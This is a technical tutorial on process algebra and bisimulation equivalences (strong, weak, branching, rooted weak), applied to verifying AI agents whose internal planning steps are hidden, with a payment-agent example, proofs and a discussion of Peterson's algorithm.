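# Verifying AI agents with hidden internal computation: weak bisimulation, observable specifications and composition under choice

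## Agents as systems with observable actions and hidden steps

Process theory, or process algebra, is the branch of computer science that describes a system by the actions it can take and the order in which it can take them. It leaves out almost everything else, including the code and the contents of memory. Two systems are equivalent if nobody interacting with them could tell them apart, and much of the theory is about what should count as telling them apart. The theory was first applied to parallel programs and communication protocols, but it also fits AI agents, which are programs (now usually built around a language model) that carry out tasks by calling tools, sending messages or spending money. People outside the agent see these actions but not the computation between them, which may be long. Someone verifying the agent would like to specify only the actions that should be visible and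 check the agent against that specification.

*A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (Groote and de Vink, 2026) traces the approach to two 1973 papers in which Robin Milner argued that the meaning of programs should rest on actions. Milner had already published on simulation, a one-sided way of comparing programs, in 1971 (*where simulation came from*, 2025). His Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS) appeared as a book in 1980. Baeten's *A Brief History of Process Algebra* gives Matthew Hennessy a share in its basic form, and the two men also devised a logic that captures its notion of equivalence. David Park gave that equivalence its modern form, bisimulation. In Alcatel-Lucent's *Robin Milner, 1934-2010* (2011), Milner recalls that the idea came up at breakfast while Park was living in his house and reading the book. Milner had defined his equivalence through a series of ever finer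 approximations. Park treated it as a fixed point, which made proofs much easier because one could exhibit a single relation and check it. Tony Hoare's Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) started in 1978 as a programming language and by 1985 had become a calculus much like Milner's. In Amsterdam, Jan Bergstra and Jan Willem Klop arrived at the Algebra of Communicating Processes (ACP) from a question about recursive programs and, by their own account, learned of CCS only later. According to *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2011), logicians and set theorists also found bisimulation at roughly the same time.

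### Transition systems and the hidden step

The basic object is the labelled transition system, which consists of a set S of states, a set Act of action labels, and a relation → ⊆ S × Act × S. A triple (s, a, s′), usually written s –a→ s′, means that the system in state s can do a and move to state s′. *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) compares a labelled transition system to an automaton without initial or final states, though in practice one usually marks a starting state. Transitions with the same label can lead from one state to different states.

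Actions are atomic events. Groote and de Vink's examples include sending an empty list to a particular recipient and starting to open a door. The label τ denotes a hidden step, which the environment can neither see nor take part in. All other actions are observable.

How does a step come to be hidden? In the ACP tradition the modeller first writes every step under its own name and then applies a hiding operator, which renames chosen actions to τ. Take an agent that handles payments. Its observable actions are *request* (a customer asks for a payment), *pay* and *cancel*. Between the request and the payment it plans. With a dot for "and then" and 0 for a process that has stopped, the detailed model is

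request.plan.pay.0

and hiding *plan* turns it into

request.τ.pay.0

Hiding has changed one label and left the states and arrows as they were, so if the agent plans in forty steps, the hidden version still has forty τ's in a row. Hiding does remove the distinction between internal actions. If the model had also contained a step *delete_log* and the modeller had hidden it, that step would now be a plain τ too, and no specification written in observable actions could mention it. The modeller therefore has to decide what to hide, based on what the verification is for, before applying any equivalence.

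### The notation of CCS

In their Freiburg lecture notes, *Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS)*, Noll and Thiemann (2025) build the calculus from seven constructs. The table gives all of them except relabelling, which only changes the names of actions. Every observable action has a partner, called its co-action, which textbooks write with a bar over the name. In plain type, the co-action of *pay* is written !pay.

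| Construct | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (inaction) | Does nothing. | 0 has no outgoing arrows. |
| a.P (prefix) | Does a, then behaves as P. | pay.0 pays once and stops. |
| P + Q (choice) | Behaves as P or as Q. The first step of either, even a hidden one, discards the other. | pay.0 + cancel.0 pays or cancels, never both. |
| P ∥ Q (parallel composition) | P and Q run side by side. An action of one and the matching co-action of the other can join into a single τ. | pay.0 ∥ !pay.0 can do τ and become 0 ∥ 0. |
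| P \ L (restriction) | Blocks the actions in L, and their co-actions, from happening on their own. | (pay.0 ∥ !pay.0) \ {pay} can do τ and nothing else. |
| A = P (recursion) | Gives P a name that P itself may use. | A = request.pay.A serves customers forever. |

People often drop a final 0 and write request.pay for request.pay.0. Prefix binds more tightly than parallel composition, which binds more tightly than choice.

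Parallel composition lets two processes synchronize, and restriction can force them to. The process pay.0 ∥ !pay.0 has three possible first steps: the left side can do *pay* with an outside partner, the right side can do !pay with an outside partner, or the two sides can synchronize with each other, which produces a τ. Restriction on *pay* removes the first two and leaves only the third. This synchronization is a rendezvous, so if one side is not ready, the other must wait and cannot leave a message to be collected later.

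This gives a second source of hidden steps, one that needs no hiding operator. Suppose the planner is a separate component that the payment agent has to consult:

(request.plan.pay.0 ∥ !plan.0) \ {plan}

The only possible first step is *request*, since restriction blocks *plan* on its own. The agent and the planner then synchronize on *plan*, which produces a τ step that is hidden from outside. The last step is *pay*. The transition system has the same shape as that of request.τ.pay.0. Hidden computation can therefore include communication between the parts of a system as well as steps private to one program.

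A specification uses the same notation as the thing it specifies. In Noll and Thiemann (2025), in *Concurrency Theory*, the implementation is a university made of a computer scientist and a coffee machine, who exchange coins and coffee behind a restriction, and the specification is a process that publishes forever. For the payment agent the two sides are

Spec = request.pay.0
Agent = request.τ.pay.0

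and what remains is to say in which sense, if any, they are equivalent.

### Why equal traces are not enough

An obvious first way to compare two agents is by their sequences of actions, as one would when comparing their logs. A trace of a process is any sequence of actions it can perform from its starting state, including unfinished sequences. Two processes are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces.

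The standard counterexample is a.(b + c) against a.b + a.c. In terms of payments:

Open = request.(pay + cancel)
Committed = request.pay + request.cancel

Both have four traces: the empty one, *request*, *request pay* and *request cancel*. But in Open, both *pay* and *cancel* are available after *request*, and the customer chooses between them. Committed has two *request* arrows from its starting state, one leading to a state where only *pay* is possible and the other to a state where only *cancel* is possible. The customer cannot control which arrow the agent takes.

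A customer, !request.!pay.0, wants only the payment, and all three actions are restricted so that the customer and the agent can interact only with each other. With Open, the customer makes the request and gets paid. With Committed, the request may lead to the state that offers only *cancel*. The customer is waiting for *pay*, so the system deadlocks. Noll and Thiemann make the same point with a drinks machine that chooses coffee or tea when the coin is inserted, and a user who drinks only coffee. No number of logged sequences would distinguish Open from Committed, because each can produce every log the other can.

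Completed traces, which end in a state with no outgoing arrows, record where a process can get stuck. They do not distinguish Open from Committed either, since both have the completed traces *request pay* and *request cancel*. But their completed traces differ when each process is placed in a larger system that blocks *pay*. Open then has only *request cancel*, while Committed also has *request* alone, because it may have taken the arrow to the state where *pay* was its only action. A congruence is an equivalence that still holds when equivalent processes are placed in the same surroundings, so completed trace equivalence is not one. Plain trace equivalence is a congruence but misses deadlocks.

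At the other extreme, requiring the two transition systems to be identical up to the names of their states is too strict. It would distinguish the processes X = a.X and Y = a.a.Y, which both do *a* forever and nothing else, because X has one state and Y has two.

### Strong bisimilarity

Park and Milner's solution lies between these extremes. The idea is to compare states as well as sequences: two states are equivalent if each can match whatever the other does, and the states they reach by doing so are again equivalent. Noll and Thiemann (2025), in *Strong Bisimulation*, define it as follows. A relation R between states is a strong bisimulation if, whenever s R t, then for every action α, τ included,

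1. if s –α→ s′, there is a t′ with t –α→ t′ and s′ R t′;
2. if t –α→ t′, there is an s′ with s –α→ s′ and s′ R t′.

Two states are strongly bisimilar, written s ~ t, if some strong bisimulation relates them. To prove that two processes are bisimilar, one writes down a relation and checks the two clauses for each pair in it. To prove that they are not, one looks for a move by one process that the other cannot match.

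Open and Committed are not strongly bisimilar. Suppose some strong bisimulation relates them. Committed can do *request* and reach pay.0. Open can match this only with its own *request*, which leads to pay + cancel, so the relation must also contain the pair pay + cancel and pay.0. This is impossible, because only pay + cancel can do *cancel*.

Strongly bisimilar processes always have the same traces and the same deadlocks, and strong bisimilarity is a congruence for every operator of CCS. Park showed that strong bisimilarity coincides with trace equivalence for deterministic processes, those in which no reachable state has two arrows with the same label leading to different states. Comparing complete sets of traces is therefore safe for a deterministic agent. It failed for Committed only because that agent's two *request* arrows lead to different states.

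Strong bisimilarity already ignores differences in what agents remember, provided that the memory never changes what they can do next. For example, an agent that counts the requests it has received can be defined by A₀ = request.A₁, A₁ = request.A₂, and so on without end. It has infinitely many states, while the process B = request.B has one. The relation that pairs every Aᵢ with B proves that A₀ and B are strongly bisimilar. Internal steps, however, can prevent two agents from being strongly bisimilar.

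### The payment agent fails because it plans

Put the payment agent to this test. Spec and Agent both start with *request*, and each can match the other. That leaves pay.0 on the side of the specification and τ.pay.0 on the side of the agent. The agent now makes its planning step. Clause 2 demands a τ from pay.0, which has none, and so the two are not strongly bisimilar. (Trace equivalence, if τ counts as a letter in the trace, rejects the agent as well.)

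This verdict is wrong if the aim is to check the agent's observable behaviour, because the specification requires only that the payment follow the customer's request, and it does. Adding the planning step to the specification would make this agent pass, but an agent that planned in two steps would then fail. The specification would have to fix the exact number of internal steps in advance, and anyone who could do that would have little need to abstract from those steps.

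Deleting every τ is not safe, because, as Amadio warns, a hidden step can make a difference even though nobody observes it. An example adapted from his compares request.(pay + cancel) with request.(τ.pay + τ.cancel). Deleting the τ's from the second process gives the first. But in the second, the agent chooses between *pay* and *cancel* by itself after the request, so a customer who is waiting for *pay* may again wait forever. A usable equivalence must ignore the τ in the payment agent, which only delays the payment, but must not ignore these two τ's, each of which removes an option. Weak bisimilarity meets both requirements by letting an observable action match the same action with any number of hidden steps around it.

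Few agents run alone, and a payment agent works alongside tools, other agents and perhaps a supervisor that can step in and cancel. A team that has verified the agent once would like to replace it with the two-action specification when analysing the whole system. This substitution is valid in every surrounding system only if the equivalence used to verify the agent is a congruence. Strong bisimilarity is a congruence, but *Properties of Weak Bisimulation* (Noll and Thiemann, 2025) shows that weak bisimilarity is preserved by prefix, parallel composition, restriction and relabelling, but not by choice.

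## Weak and branching bisimulation

Milner's weak bisimulation still matches processes step by step but relaxes what counts as a match. In particular, a process may match a hidden step by doing nothing, which is what the payment agent's specification needed.

### Weak transitions

Write s ⇒ s′ if hidden steps alone lead from s to s′. Any number will do, including none, so s ⇒ s always holds. For an observable action a, write s =a⇒ s′ if there are states u and v such that

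s ⇒ u –a→ v ⇒ s′

Both kinds of double arrow are weak transitions. The process request.τ.pay.0 has one ordinary outgoing transition but two weak *request* transitions, since a weak transition can end at τ.pay.0 or continue through the hidden step to pay.0.

Katoen and Noll (2017), in *Weak bisimulation*, give Milner's definition in the form that people use in practice. A relation R between states is a weak bisimulation if, whenever s R t,

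1. if s –a→ s′ for an observable action a, there is a t′ with t =a⇒ t′ and s′ R t′;
2. if s –τ→ s′, there is a t′ with t ⇒ t′ and s′ R t′;
3. the same two conditions hold with s and t exchanged.

Two states are weakly bisimilar, written s ≈ t, if some weak bisimulation relates them. In condition 2, t′ may be t itself, so a specification with no hidden steps can match an agent that takes forty.

The definition is asymmetric because it matches a single step of one process with a weak transition of the other. *Bisimilarity for Processes with Internal Activities* (Mennicke, 2022) uses a more symmetrical version, in which each weak transition of one process must have a matching weak transition of the other. Exactly the same relations satisfy both versions. One direction is immediate, since a single step is already a weak transition, and so a relation that matches every weak transition also matches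 every single step.

For the other half, suppose that a relation R satisfies the one-step conditions, with s R t and s =a⇒ s′. This weak transition is a finite chain of single steps, one of them an a and the rest hidden. By the one-step conditions, t can match the first step, and R relates the two resulting states, so the same argument applies to each remaining step in turn. Each hidden step is matched by zero or more hidden steps, and the a-step by one a with zero or more hidden steps around it. Together, the matching steps contain exactly one a, and the rest are hidden. So t =a⇒ t′ for some t′ with s′ R t′. The argument for s ⇒ s′ is the same without the a.

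People prefer the one-step form because it leaves less to check. An agent that is about to take forty hidden planning steps and then pay has one outgoing arrow but 42 weak transitions: one to each of the 41 states it can reach by hidden steps (including its current one), and one *pay* transition. The symmetrical version requires a match for all 42.

### The payment agent passes

For Spec = request.pay.0 and Agent = request.τ.pay.0, a relation with four pairs suffices. The specification's state is on the left of each:

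R = {(Spec, Agent), (pay.0, τ.pay.0), (pay.0, pay.0), (0, 0)}

The table goes through every step that either side can make from each pair.

| Pair | Step | Answer | New pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Spec, Agent) | Spec does *request* and becomes pay.0. | Agent does *request* and becomes τ.pay.0. | (pay.0, τ.pay.0) |
| (Spec, Agent) | Agent does *request* and becomes τ.pay.0. | Spec does *request* and becomes pay.0. | (pay.0, τ.pay.0) |
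| (pay.0, τ.pay.0) | The left side does *pay* and stops. | The right side does τ, then *pay*, and stops. | (0, 0) |
| (pay.0, τ.pay.0) | The right side does τ and becomes pay.0. | The left side stays where it is. | (pay.0, pay.0) |
| (pay.0, pay.0) | Either side does *pay* and stops. | The other side does *pay* and stops. | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | Neither side can move. | | |

Every new pair is in R, so R is a weak bisimulation and Spec ≈ Agent. Strong bisimulation fails on the fourth row. If the agent plans in forty steps instead of one, the relation pairs pay.0 with each of the 41 states from the start of planning to the payment. Adding the pair of starting states and the pair of stopped states gives 43 pairs, and the specification does not change.

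An agent that runs forever may still need only a small relation. Katoen and Noll's example is a buffer, which could equally be a queue of tasks waiting for an agent. The specification is a queue that holds up to two items, so it has three states, for zero, one or two items. The implementation is a pair of cells that hold one item each. Items enter the front cell, move to the back cell in a hidden step, and leave from there. The implementation has four states, because a single item can be in either cell. The relation pairs each state of the cells with the queue state that has the same number of items.

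In one pair of states, the only item is still in the front cell. The queue can accept another item or release the one it has, but the cells must take a hidden step before they can do either. A weak transition can include that hidden step, so the cells can match both actions. The hidden step leaves the number of items unchanged, and the queue matches it by staying in the same state. The remaining pairs match step for step, so the two systems are weakly bisimilar. They are not strongly bisimilar, because the queue has no hidden step to match the one the cells take.

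### The check as a game

The same check can be described as a game between two players. The attacker tries to show that two processes differ, and the defender tries to show that they do not. A position is a pair of states. In each round the attacker takes a single step in either process, and the defender must answer with a matching weak transition in the other. A player who cannot move loses. If the game goes on forever, the defender wins.

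Two states are weakly bisimilar exactly when the defender can win from them whatever the attacker does, a theorem that Katoen and Noll credit to Stirling and Thomas. A weak bisimulation is in effect a strategy for the defender, who answers each move so that the new position is again in the relation. The table above shows such a strategy.

Winning once proves nothing, because the attacker may have played badly. To refute an equivalence, the attacker needs a line of play that beats every defence. Consider the pair that made it unsafe to delete hidden steps:

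Open = request.(pay + cancel)
Internal = request.(τ.pay + τ.cancel)

The attacker wins in three rounds.

1. The attacker does *request* with Internal, reaching τ.pay + τ.cancel. The defender has to do *request* with Open, reaching pay + cancel.
2. The attacker takes the hidden step that leads to pay.0. The defender must answer with hidden steps of pay + cancel, which has none, and so stays there.
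3. The attacker changes sides and does *cancel* with pay + cancel. The defender is left with pay.0, which cannot do *cancel* however many hidden steps one allows.

The defender never had a choice, so Open and Internal are not weakly bisimilar.

The attacker wins because it can switch sides in the last round. If it had to stay with Internal, it could only commit to an action and then perform it, and Open has both actions available. If it had to stay with Open, it would choose *pay* or *cancel* after the request, and the defender would answer with the matching hidden step and then the action. Each process can therefore imitate the other, so checking imitation in each direction separately would have missed the difference. The hidden step in Agent doesn't help the attacker in this way, since *pay* is the only action available both before and after it.

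### What happens along the way

A weak transition may pass through several states, and weak bisimulation compares only its endpoints. In 1989 van Glabbeek and Weijland, in *Branching time and abstraction in bisimulation semantics*, proposed a stricter relation, branching bisimulation, that takes the states in between into account. *Actions, behaviour, equivalence and abstraction*, a textbook chapter on the modelling language mCRL2, defines it as follows (leaving aside its conditions on successful termination). A relation R is a branching bisimulation if, whenever s R t and s –α→ s′, either

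- α is τ and s′ R t, or
- there are states t′ and t″ with t ⇒ t′ –α→ t″, such that s R t′ and s′ R t″,

and the same holds with s and t exchanged.

Branching bisimulation adds the requirement s R t′. Before t performs α, it may take hidden steps, but the state t′ they lead to must still be related to s. The definition also omits hidden steps after α. Allowing them would change nothing as long as every state they pass through also had to be related to s′.

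The payment agent passes this test too. Only its answer in the third row of the table uses a hidden step, where τ.pay.0 becomes pay.0 before it pays. The specification is in state pay.0 at that moment, and R relates pay.0 to itself.

A pair of agents that weak bisimulation accepts and branching bisimulation rejects has to differ in an intermediate state. Take

Window = request.(cancel + τ.pay)
Shortcut = request.(cancel + τ.pay) + request.pay

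In Window, after making a request, the customer can cancel until a hidden step commits the agent to paying. Shortcut can behave the same way, but it also has a second *request* arrow that leads straight to pay.0, where the customer can no longer cancel.

They are weakly bisimilar. Relate Shortcut to Window and every later state to itself. The only step that needs thought is Shortcut's extra one, Shortcut –request→ pay.0. Window answers it by doing *request* and then the hidden step:

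Window –request→ cancel + τ.pay –τ→ pay.0

This is a weak *request* transition, and both sides are now in the state pay.0. The equivalence is an instance of Milner's third τ-law, α.(P + τ.Q) ≈ α.(P + τ.Q) + α.Q, with *cancel* for P and *pay* for Q.

Branching bisimulation fails at that step. Suppose that some branching bisimulation relates the two agents, and let Shortcut go to pay.0. Window has no hidden step to make before the request, so it must answer with Window –request→ cancel + τ.pay. The relation must then contain the pair pay.0 and cancel + τ.pay. But only cancel + τ.pay can do *cancel*, so no branching bisimulation can contain this pair. Weak bisimulation avoids the problem because it lets Window's answer include the hidden step after the request, which takes it to pay.0, where cancelling is no longer possible.

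The difference also appears if the attacker may undo the latest step of either process. The defender must then match the undo in the other process, again using any number of hidden steps, including none. After Shortcut has gone to pay.0, the defender's best answer is to take Window to pay.0 as well. The attacker then undoes Window's hidden step, which returns it to cancel + τ.pay. Shortcut reached pay.0 by a *request*, so it has no hidden step to undo, and the defender must leave it there. The attacker does *cancel* with Window, which Shortcut cannot match, and wins. In general, adding undo turns the weak game into an exact test for branching bisimilarity.

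Not every difference in the placing of hidden steps counts as a difference in branching structure. The textbook chapter works through a pair that, in terms of payments, is

pay + τ.(pay + cancel) and cancel + τ.(pay + cancel)

One agent starts with *pay* available and the other with *cancel*, but each has a hidden step to a state that offers both actions, and taking that step rules nothing out. Either agent can therefore match the other's immediate action by taking its hidden step first, so the two are branching bisimilar. The chapter calls a hidden step inert when the states before and after it are branching bisimilar. The step from cancel + τ.pay to pay.0 is not inert, because the customer can no longer cancel after it.

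Delay bisimilarity lies between weak and branching bisimilarity. It allows hidden steps before the matching action but not after it, and unlike branching bisimilarity, it does not require the states before the action to match. It does not relate Window and Shortcut, because matching them would require Window to take a hidden step after the request. It does relate some other pairs that branching bisimilarity does not, including one shown below.

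### The case for each relation

Suppose the specification is Window, because customers should have a chance to cancel after every request. A check for weak bisimilarity would pass Shortcut, an agent that sometimes gives them no such chance. This seems a clear reason to use branching bisimilarity to verify agents instead.

A defender of weak bisimilarity can reply that nothing in Window determines how long the chance to cancel lasts, so the agent may make its hidden step before the customer can react. A customer who tries to cancel and finds that only *pay* is possible cannot tell whether Window made its hidden step or Shortcut took its extra arrow. No surroundings built with the operators of CCS can distinguish the two agents, even with choice, since neither agent starts with a hidden step. If observation means only synchronizing on actions, the intermediate state makes no difference, and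 an equivalence that rejects Shortcut raises a false alarm.

This reply is a good one for as long as the surroundings stay that simple. They need not. Consider

Eager = request.(cancel + τ.pay + pay)

which can pay at once while cancelling is still possible. It is weakly and even delay bisimilar to Window, because Window can answer the immediate payment with its hidden step followed by *pay*. It is not branching bisimilar to Window, because the hidden step passes through pay.0, where *cancel* is gone. Without the request, and with letters for the actions, this is the pair a + τ.b + b and a + τ.b, which *One Energy Game for the Spectrum between Branching Bisimilarity and Weak Trace* (2024) uses to show how an attacker with additional moves can defeat a claim of branching bisimilarity.

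Suppose the agent has a display that can show which observable actions are currently possible, without performing any of them. With Eager, a customer can see that *pay* is possible and then cancel. With Window, that sequence cannot occur, because *pay* becomes possible only after *cancel* is no longer possible. The display therefore turns the hidden difference between Eager and Window into a difference in traces. A supervisor that polls an agent for its available actions before deciding whether to intervene would reveal the same difference.

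The Michael-Scott queue lets several threads of a program add and remove items at once without locking each other out. Verifying it involves finding the linearization points, the hidden steps at which an operation takes effect for the other threads. *Proving Linearizability via Branching Bisimulation* (2016) reports two states of this queue, s₁ and s₃, that the CADP verification tools classify as weakly but not branching bisimilar. A hidden step leads from s₁ to s₂. Weak bisimulation matches this step with the path from s₃ through s₄ to s₅, where s₅ is equivalent to s₂ but s₄ is not. Because weak bisimulation ignores s₄, it fails to preserve the linearization points.

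Van Glabbeek says he knows of no application in which weak bisimilarity works well but the extra distinctions of branching bisimilarity cause problems. The textbook chapter argues on theoretical grounds that if an equivalence should ignore a hidden step that merely follows another action, and should still hold when processes are put in parallel, then branching bisimilarity with a condition on first steps is the natural finest choice. Most of the literature uses weak bisimilarity because it came first.

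For many years, tool builders thought the choice between weak and branching bisimilarity hardly mattered. Groote and de Vink recall that the mCRL2 group generally proved implementations branching bisimilar to their specifications, believing that weak bisimilarity would give the same answer for any practical system. The textbook chapter still says the choice "hardly ever matters" in practice, apart from the speed of the algorithms. Groote, Jansen and colleagues, in their slides *An O(m log n) algorithm for stuttering equivalence and branching bisimulation*, also treat the two as equally good in practice and prefer branching bisimilarity because it is faster to compute.

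A sensible approach that does not depend on the belief is to run the branching check first. Branching bisimilar systems are always weakly bisimilar, so an agent that passes does not need the weak check. If the agent fails, the engineer can run the weak check as well. If it passes that one, the agent and its specification agree on everything except some intermediate state, and the engineer can find that state and ask whether anything in the agent's environment could make use of it.

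### Peterson's algorithm

Groote and de Vink's counterexample to the belief is a standard exercise, the mutual exclusion problem. Several processes run in cycles that each include a critical section, and at most one process may be in its critical section at any time (Groote and Keiren 2021, *Tutorial*). Two payment agents that write to the same account would be an example.

When mutual exclusion algorithms go wrong, the fault lies in their hidden steps. In a naive version that Groote and Keiren analyse, each process waits until the other's flag is down, then raises its own and enters the critical section. Both may check at the same moment, find no flag raised, and enter together. If each raises its flag before checking, they can't both enter, but they may wait for each other forever. Peterson's algorithm for two processes avoids this with a shared variable that records whose turn it is. A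 process raises its flag, gives the turn to the other process, and waits until the other's flag is down or the turn has come back to it. It lowers its flag after leaving the critical section. An observer sees the processes enter and leave, but doesn't see them read or write the flags and the turn.

Groote and de Vink say only that reducing the algorithm by weak bisimilarity and by branching bisimilarity gives slightly different results. Van Glabbeek, using an analysis that Bouali published in 1992, reports that the smallest system branching bisimilar to the algorithm has 17 states and the smallest weakly bisimilar to it has 14.

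The three-state difference is enough to change a verification result. The 14-state system cannot be branching bisimilar to Peterson's algorithm, because 17 is the minimum number of states for a system that is. So if an engineer used the 14-state system as the specification, the algorithm would pass the weak check but fail the branching one, even though nothing is wrong with it.

This looks like the example van Glabbeek said he did not know of, where weak bisimilarity does better. He argues that weak bisimilarity is also a poor tool for this job. The algorithm shrinks to at most 9 states under coupled simulation, a coarser relation that Parrow and Sjödin proposed in 1992, and to 4 under failures semantics, which records a process's traces and the actions it may refuse after each one.

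Coupled simulation disregards how many stages a hidden decision takes. Compare an agent that decides in one go with an agent that first decides whether to refuse:

request.(τ.card + τ.transfer + τ.refuse)
request.(τ.refuse + τ.(τ.card + τ.transfer))

Both agents give the customer the same three possible outcomes. Weak bisimilarity distinguishes them because the staged agent passes through a state in which it has ruled out refusing but has not yet chosen between a card payment and a transfer, and the other agent does not. Coupled simulation equates them through the additional law τ.(τ.x + y) = τ.x + y. Peterson's algorithm also determines which process goes next through a series of hidden writes, which is probably a good part of why it shrinks so much further.

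Even weak bisimilarity is too strict for the most obvious specification of mutual exclusion. *Process Equivalence Problems as Energy Games* (2023) sets Peterson's algorithm beside a process in which either A or B enters and must leave before anyone enters again:

Mutex = enterA.leaveA.Mutex + enterB.leaveB.Mutex

The attacker can win this game. It first has both processes in the algorithm raise their flags and give away the turn, with A doing so last, so that B has the turn. These steps are all hidden, and Mutex, which has no hidden steps, stays where it is. The attacker then plays *enterA* in Mutex, and the defender can't match it, because in the algorithm A must wait until B has entered and left. The algorithm never lets both processes in at once, but it still fails the check because its hidden steps settle the order of entry, while the specification leaves that order open until a process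 enters.

Van Glabbeek conjectures that, in general, where weak bisimilarity does better than branching bisimilarity, neither is really suitable, and one needs coupled simulation or something coarser. He illustrates this with Peterson's algorithm, and one algorithm is little evidence for a general claim, but the Mutex game does support him in this case. Moving from branching to weak bisimilarity saves three states, but a correct algorithm is still not equivalent to its specification.

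## Why choice breaks weak bisimilarity and how a condition on first steps repairs it

The checks so far compare an agent with its specification in isolation. Whether the specification can replace the agent in a larger system depends on how that system connects the agent to its other parts. Choice is the operator that can make this replacement fail, because even a hidden step can remove an option.

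### Contexts and congruence

A context is a system with a gap in it. If C is a context, then C[P] is the system with P in the gap. For example,

C[·] = (· ∥ !request.!pay.0) \ {request, pay}

puts a process together with a customer who makes a request and waits for the payment. In this notation, an equivalence is a congruence if C[P] and C[Q] are equivalent for every context C and all equivalent P and Q.

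There are infinitely many contexts, but each consists of finitely many operators wrapped around the gap, so it is enough to show that each operator preserves the equivalence. Tian (2017), in *Further Formalization of the Process Algebra CCS in HOL4*, defines contexts this way in the proof assistant HOL4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The bare gap is a context, and wrapping a prefix, a choice, a parallel composition, a restriction or a relabelling around a context gives another one. P may be recursive, but these rules never place the gap inside a recursive definition.

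### Why parallel composition is safe

Bengtson (2026), in *The Calculus of Communicating Systems*, formalises much of Milner's 1989 textbook in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and proves that every operator except choice preserves weak bisimilarity. This version of CCS omits relabelling, which Tian's proofs cover, but includes replication, an operator that runs unlimited copies of a process in parallel.

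Parallel composition matters most for agents because it models how an agent interacts with its customers, tools and supervisors. To prove that it preserves weak bisimilarity, we define S as the relation containing the pair (P ∥ T, Q ∥ T) for all weakly bisimilar P and Q and every process T. To show that S is a weak bisimulation, we consider each way P ∥ T can take a step.

- P moves alone, with P –α→ P′. Since P ≈ Q, there is a matching weak transition from Q to some Q′ with P′ ≈ Q′. Q ∥ T can take the same steps while T stands still, and it arrives at Q′ ∥ T.
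- T moves alone and becomes T′. Q ∥ T can take the same step and arrives at Q ∥ T′.
- P and T synchronize, with P doing a and T doing !a. Outside observers see only a τ. Q can also do a, perhaps with hidden steps around it. So Q ∥ T first takes the hidden steps that come before a, then synchronizes, then takes the hidden steps that follow. All of these steps are hidden, and they lead to Q′ ∥ T′ with P′ ≈ Q′.

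The new pair is in S in every case, and the argument for steps of Q ∥ T is the same with the roles exchanged. Therefore P ∥ T ≈ Q ∥ T.

The proof works because Q's hidden steps do not change T. For example, a customer waiting while the agent plans for forty steps is still waiting afterwards, with the same options.

### How choice breaks it

The processes pay.0 and τ.pay.0 are weakly bisimilar. The relation that proved the payment agent correct contains the three pairs needed to show it: (pay.0, τ.pay.0), (pay.0, pay.0) and (0, 0). Now suppose that a designer adds a cancel button as an alternative to each process, using the context · + cancel.0:

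Direct = pay + cancel
Delayed = τ.pay + cancel

The attacker wins the weak bisimulation game on this pair in two rounds.

1. The attacker takes the hidden step of Delayed. The step belongs to the left component, so choice discards the right one, and the process becomes pay.0. The defender must answer with hidden steps of Direct, which has none, and so stays at pay + cancel.
2. The attacker switches to pay + cancel and does *cancel*. The defender is left with pay.0, which cannot match it.

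So pay.0 ≈ τ.pay.0, but pay.0 + cancel.0 and τ.pay.0 + cancel.0 are not weakly bisimilar. Weak bisimilarity is therefore not a congruence.

The game correctly distinguishes Direct from Delayed, because they behave differently when each runs in parallel with a customer who wants only to cancel, !cancel.0, and both actions are restricted. With Direct, the customer can always cancel. Delayed may take its hidden step first, which removes the option to cancel and leaves the customer waiting forever, even though the customer has done nothing and the agent has taken no visible action.

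The proof for parallel composition fails for choice when P takes a hidden step and Q answers by taking no step. In a parallel composition, T is still present on both sides afterwards. In a choice, P's hidden step discards the alternative, while Q takes no step and so keeps it. In Bengtson's formalisation, a weak transition from P to P′ always gives a weak transition from P ∥ Q to P′ ∥ Q. The corresponding lemma for choice, which gives a weak transition from P + Q to P′, has the extra assumption that P and P′ are different, which excludes the reply of taking no step.

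Once a hidden step has resolved the choice, further hidden steps have no effect on it. The processes τ.pay + cancel and τ.τ.pay + cancel are weakly bisimilar because the first τ discards *cancel* in both, leaving nothing for the second to discard. A repair therefore needs to distinguish only between no hidden steps and at least one, and only at the start.

### Rooted weak bisimilarity

Write P =τ⇒ P′ if P can reach P′ by one or more hidden steps. Unlike P ⇒ P′, this excludes standing still. Milner's repair, rooted weak bisimilarity, is written P ≈ᶜ Q and holds if, for every action α, τ included,

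1. if P –α→ P′, there is a Q′ with Q =α⇒ Q′ and P′ ≈ Q′;
2. if Q –α→ Q′, there is a P′ with P =α⇒ P′ and P′ ≈ Q′.

For an observable first step, this requirement is the same as before. But a hidden first step must now be matched by at least one hidden step. After the first step, the definition requires only ordinary weak bisimilarity (≈, not ≈ᶜ), so either process may again match a hidden step by doing nothing.

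The pair pay.0 and τ.pay.0 fails the condition because τ.pay.0 has a hidden first step and pay.0 has none. The payment agent and its specification pass because both start with *request*, and the states after it, pay.0 and τ.pay.0, need only be weakly bisimilar. If neither of two processes has a hidden first step, then ≈ᶜ and ≈ agree on them. Tian calls such processes stable. Noll and Thiemann point out that the queue for two items and its implementation by two cells pass because neither has a hidden first step, since both start empty and an empty buffer can only accept an item.

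It is not enough for both processes to have some hidden first step. Compare

τ.(cancel + τ.pay) and cancel + τ.pay

The processes τ.(cancel.0 + τ.pay.0) and cancel.0 + τ.pay.0 are weakly bisimilar, and each can start with a τ. The first process's initial τ leaves *cancel* possible, but the second's only τ leads to pay.0, so rooted weak bisimilarity rejects the pair. If both processes also offer *refuse* as an initial option, the first can reach a state in which *refuse* is gone and *cancel* remains, while the second cannot.

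Transitivity is the awkward part of proving that ≈ᶜ is an equivalence. Suppose P ≈ᶜ Q and Q ≈ᶜ R, and P takes a step. Q may match it with a path of several steps, but the definition only covers how R matches a single step of Q. So let R match the first step on Q's path under the root condition and the remaining steps under weak bisimilarity. If P's step was hidden, Q's path contains at least one hidden step, and by the root condition R's path does too. Tian built on Monica Nesi's 1990s formalisation of CCS and added this proof, which it lacked.

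### Choice preserves the repaired relation

Suppose P ≈ᶜ Q, let R be any process, and let P + R take a step labelled α to some S. The step comes either from P or from R.

If the step comes from P, then P –α→ S. By the root condition, there is a Q′ with Q =α⇒ Q′ and S ≈ Q′. This path contains at least one step, even when α is τ, so Q + R can follow the same path, discarding R at the first step. Hence Q + R =α⇒ Q′, as required.

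If the step comes from R, then Q + R can take the same step to S, and S ≈ S. The same argument applies to steps of Q + R, with P and Q exchanged. Therefore P + R ≈ᶜ Q + R.

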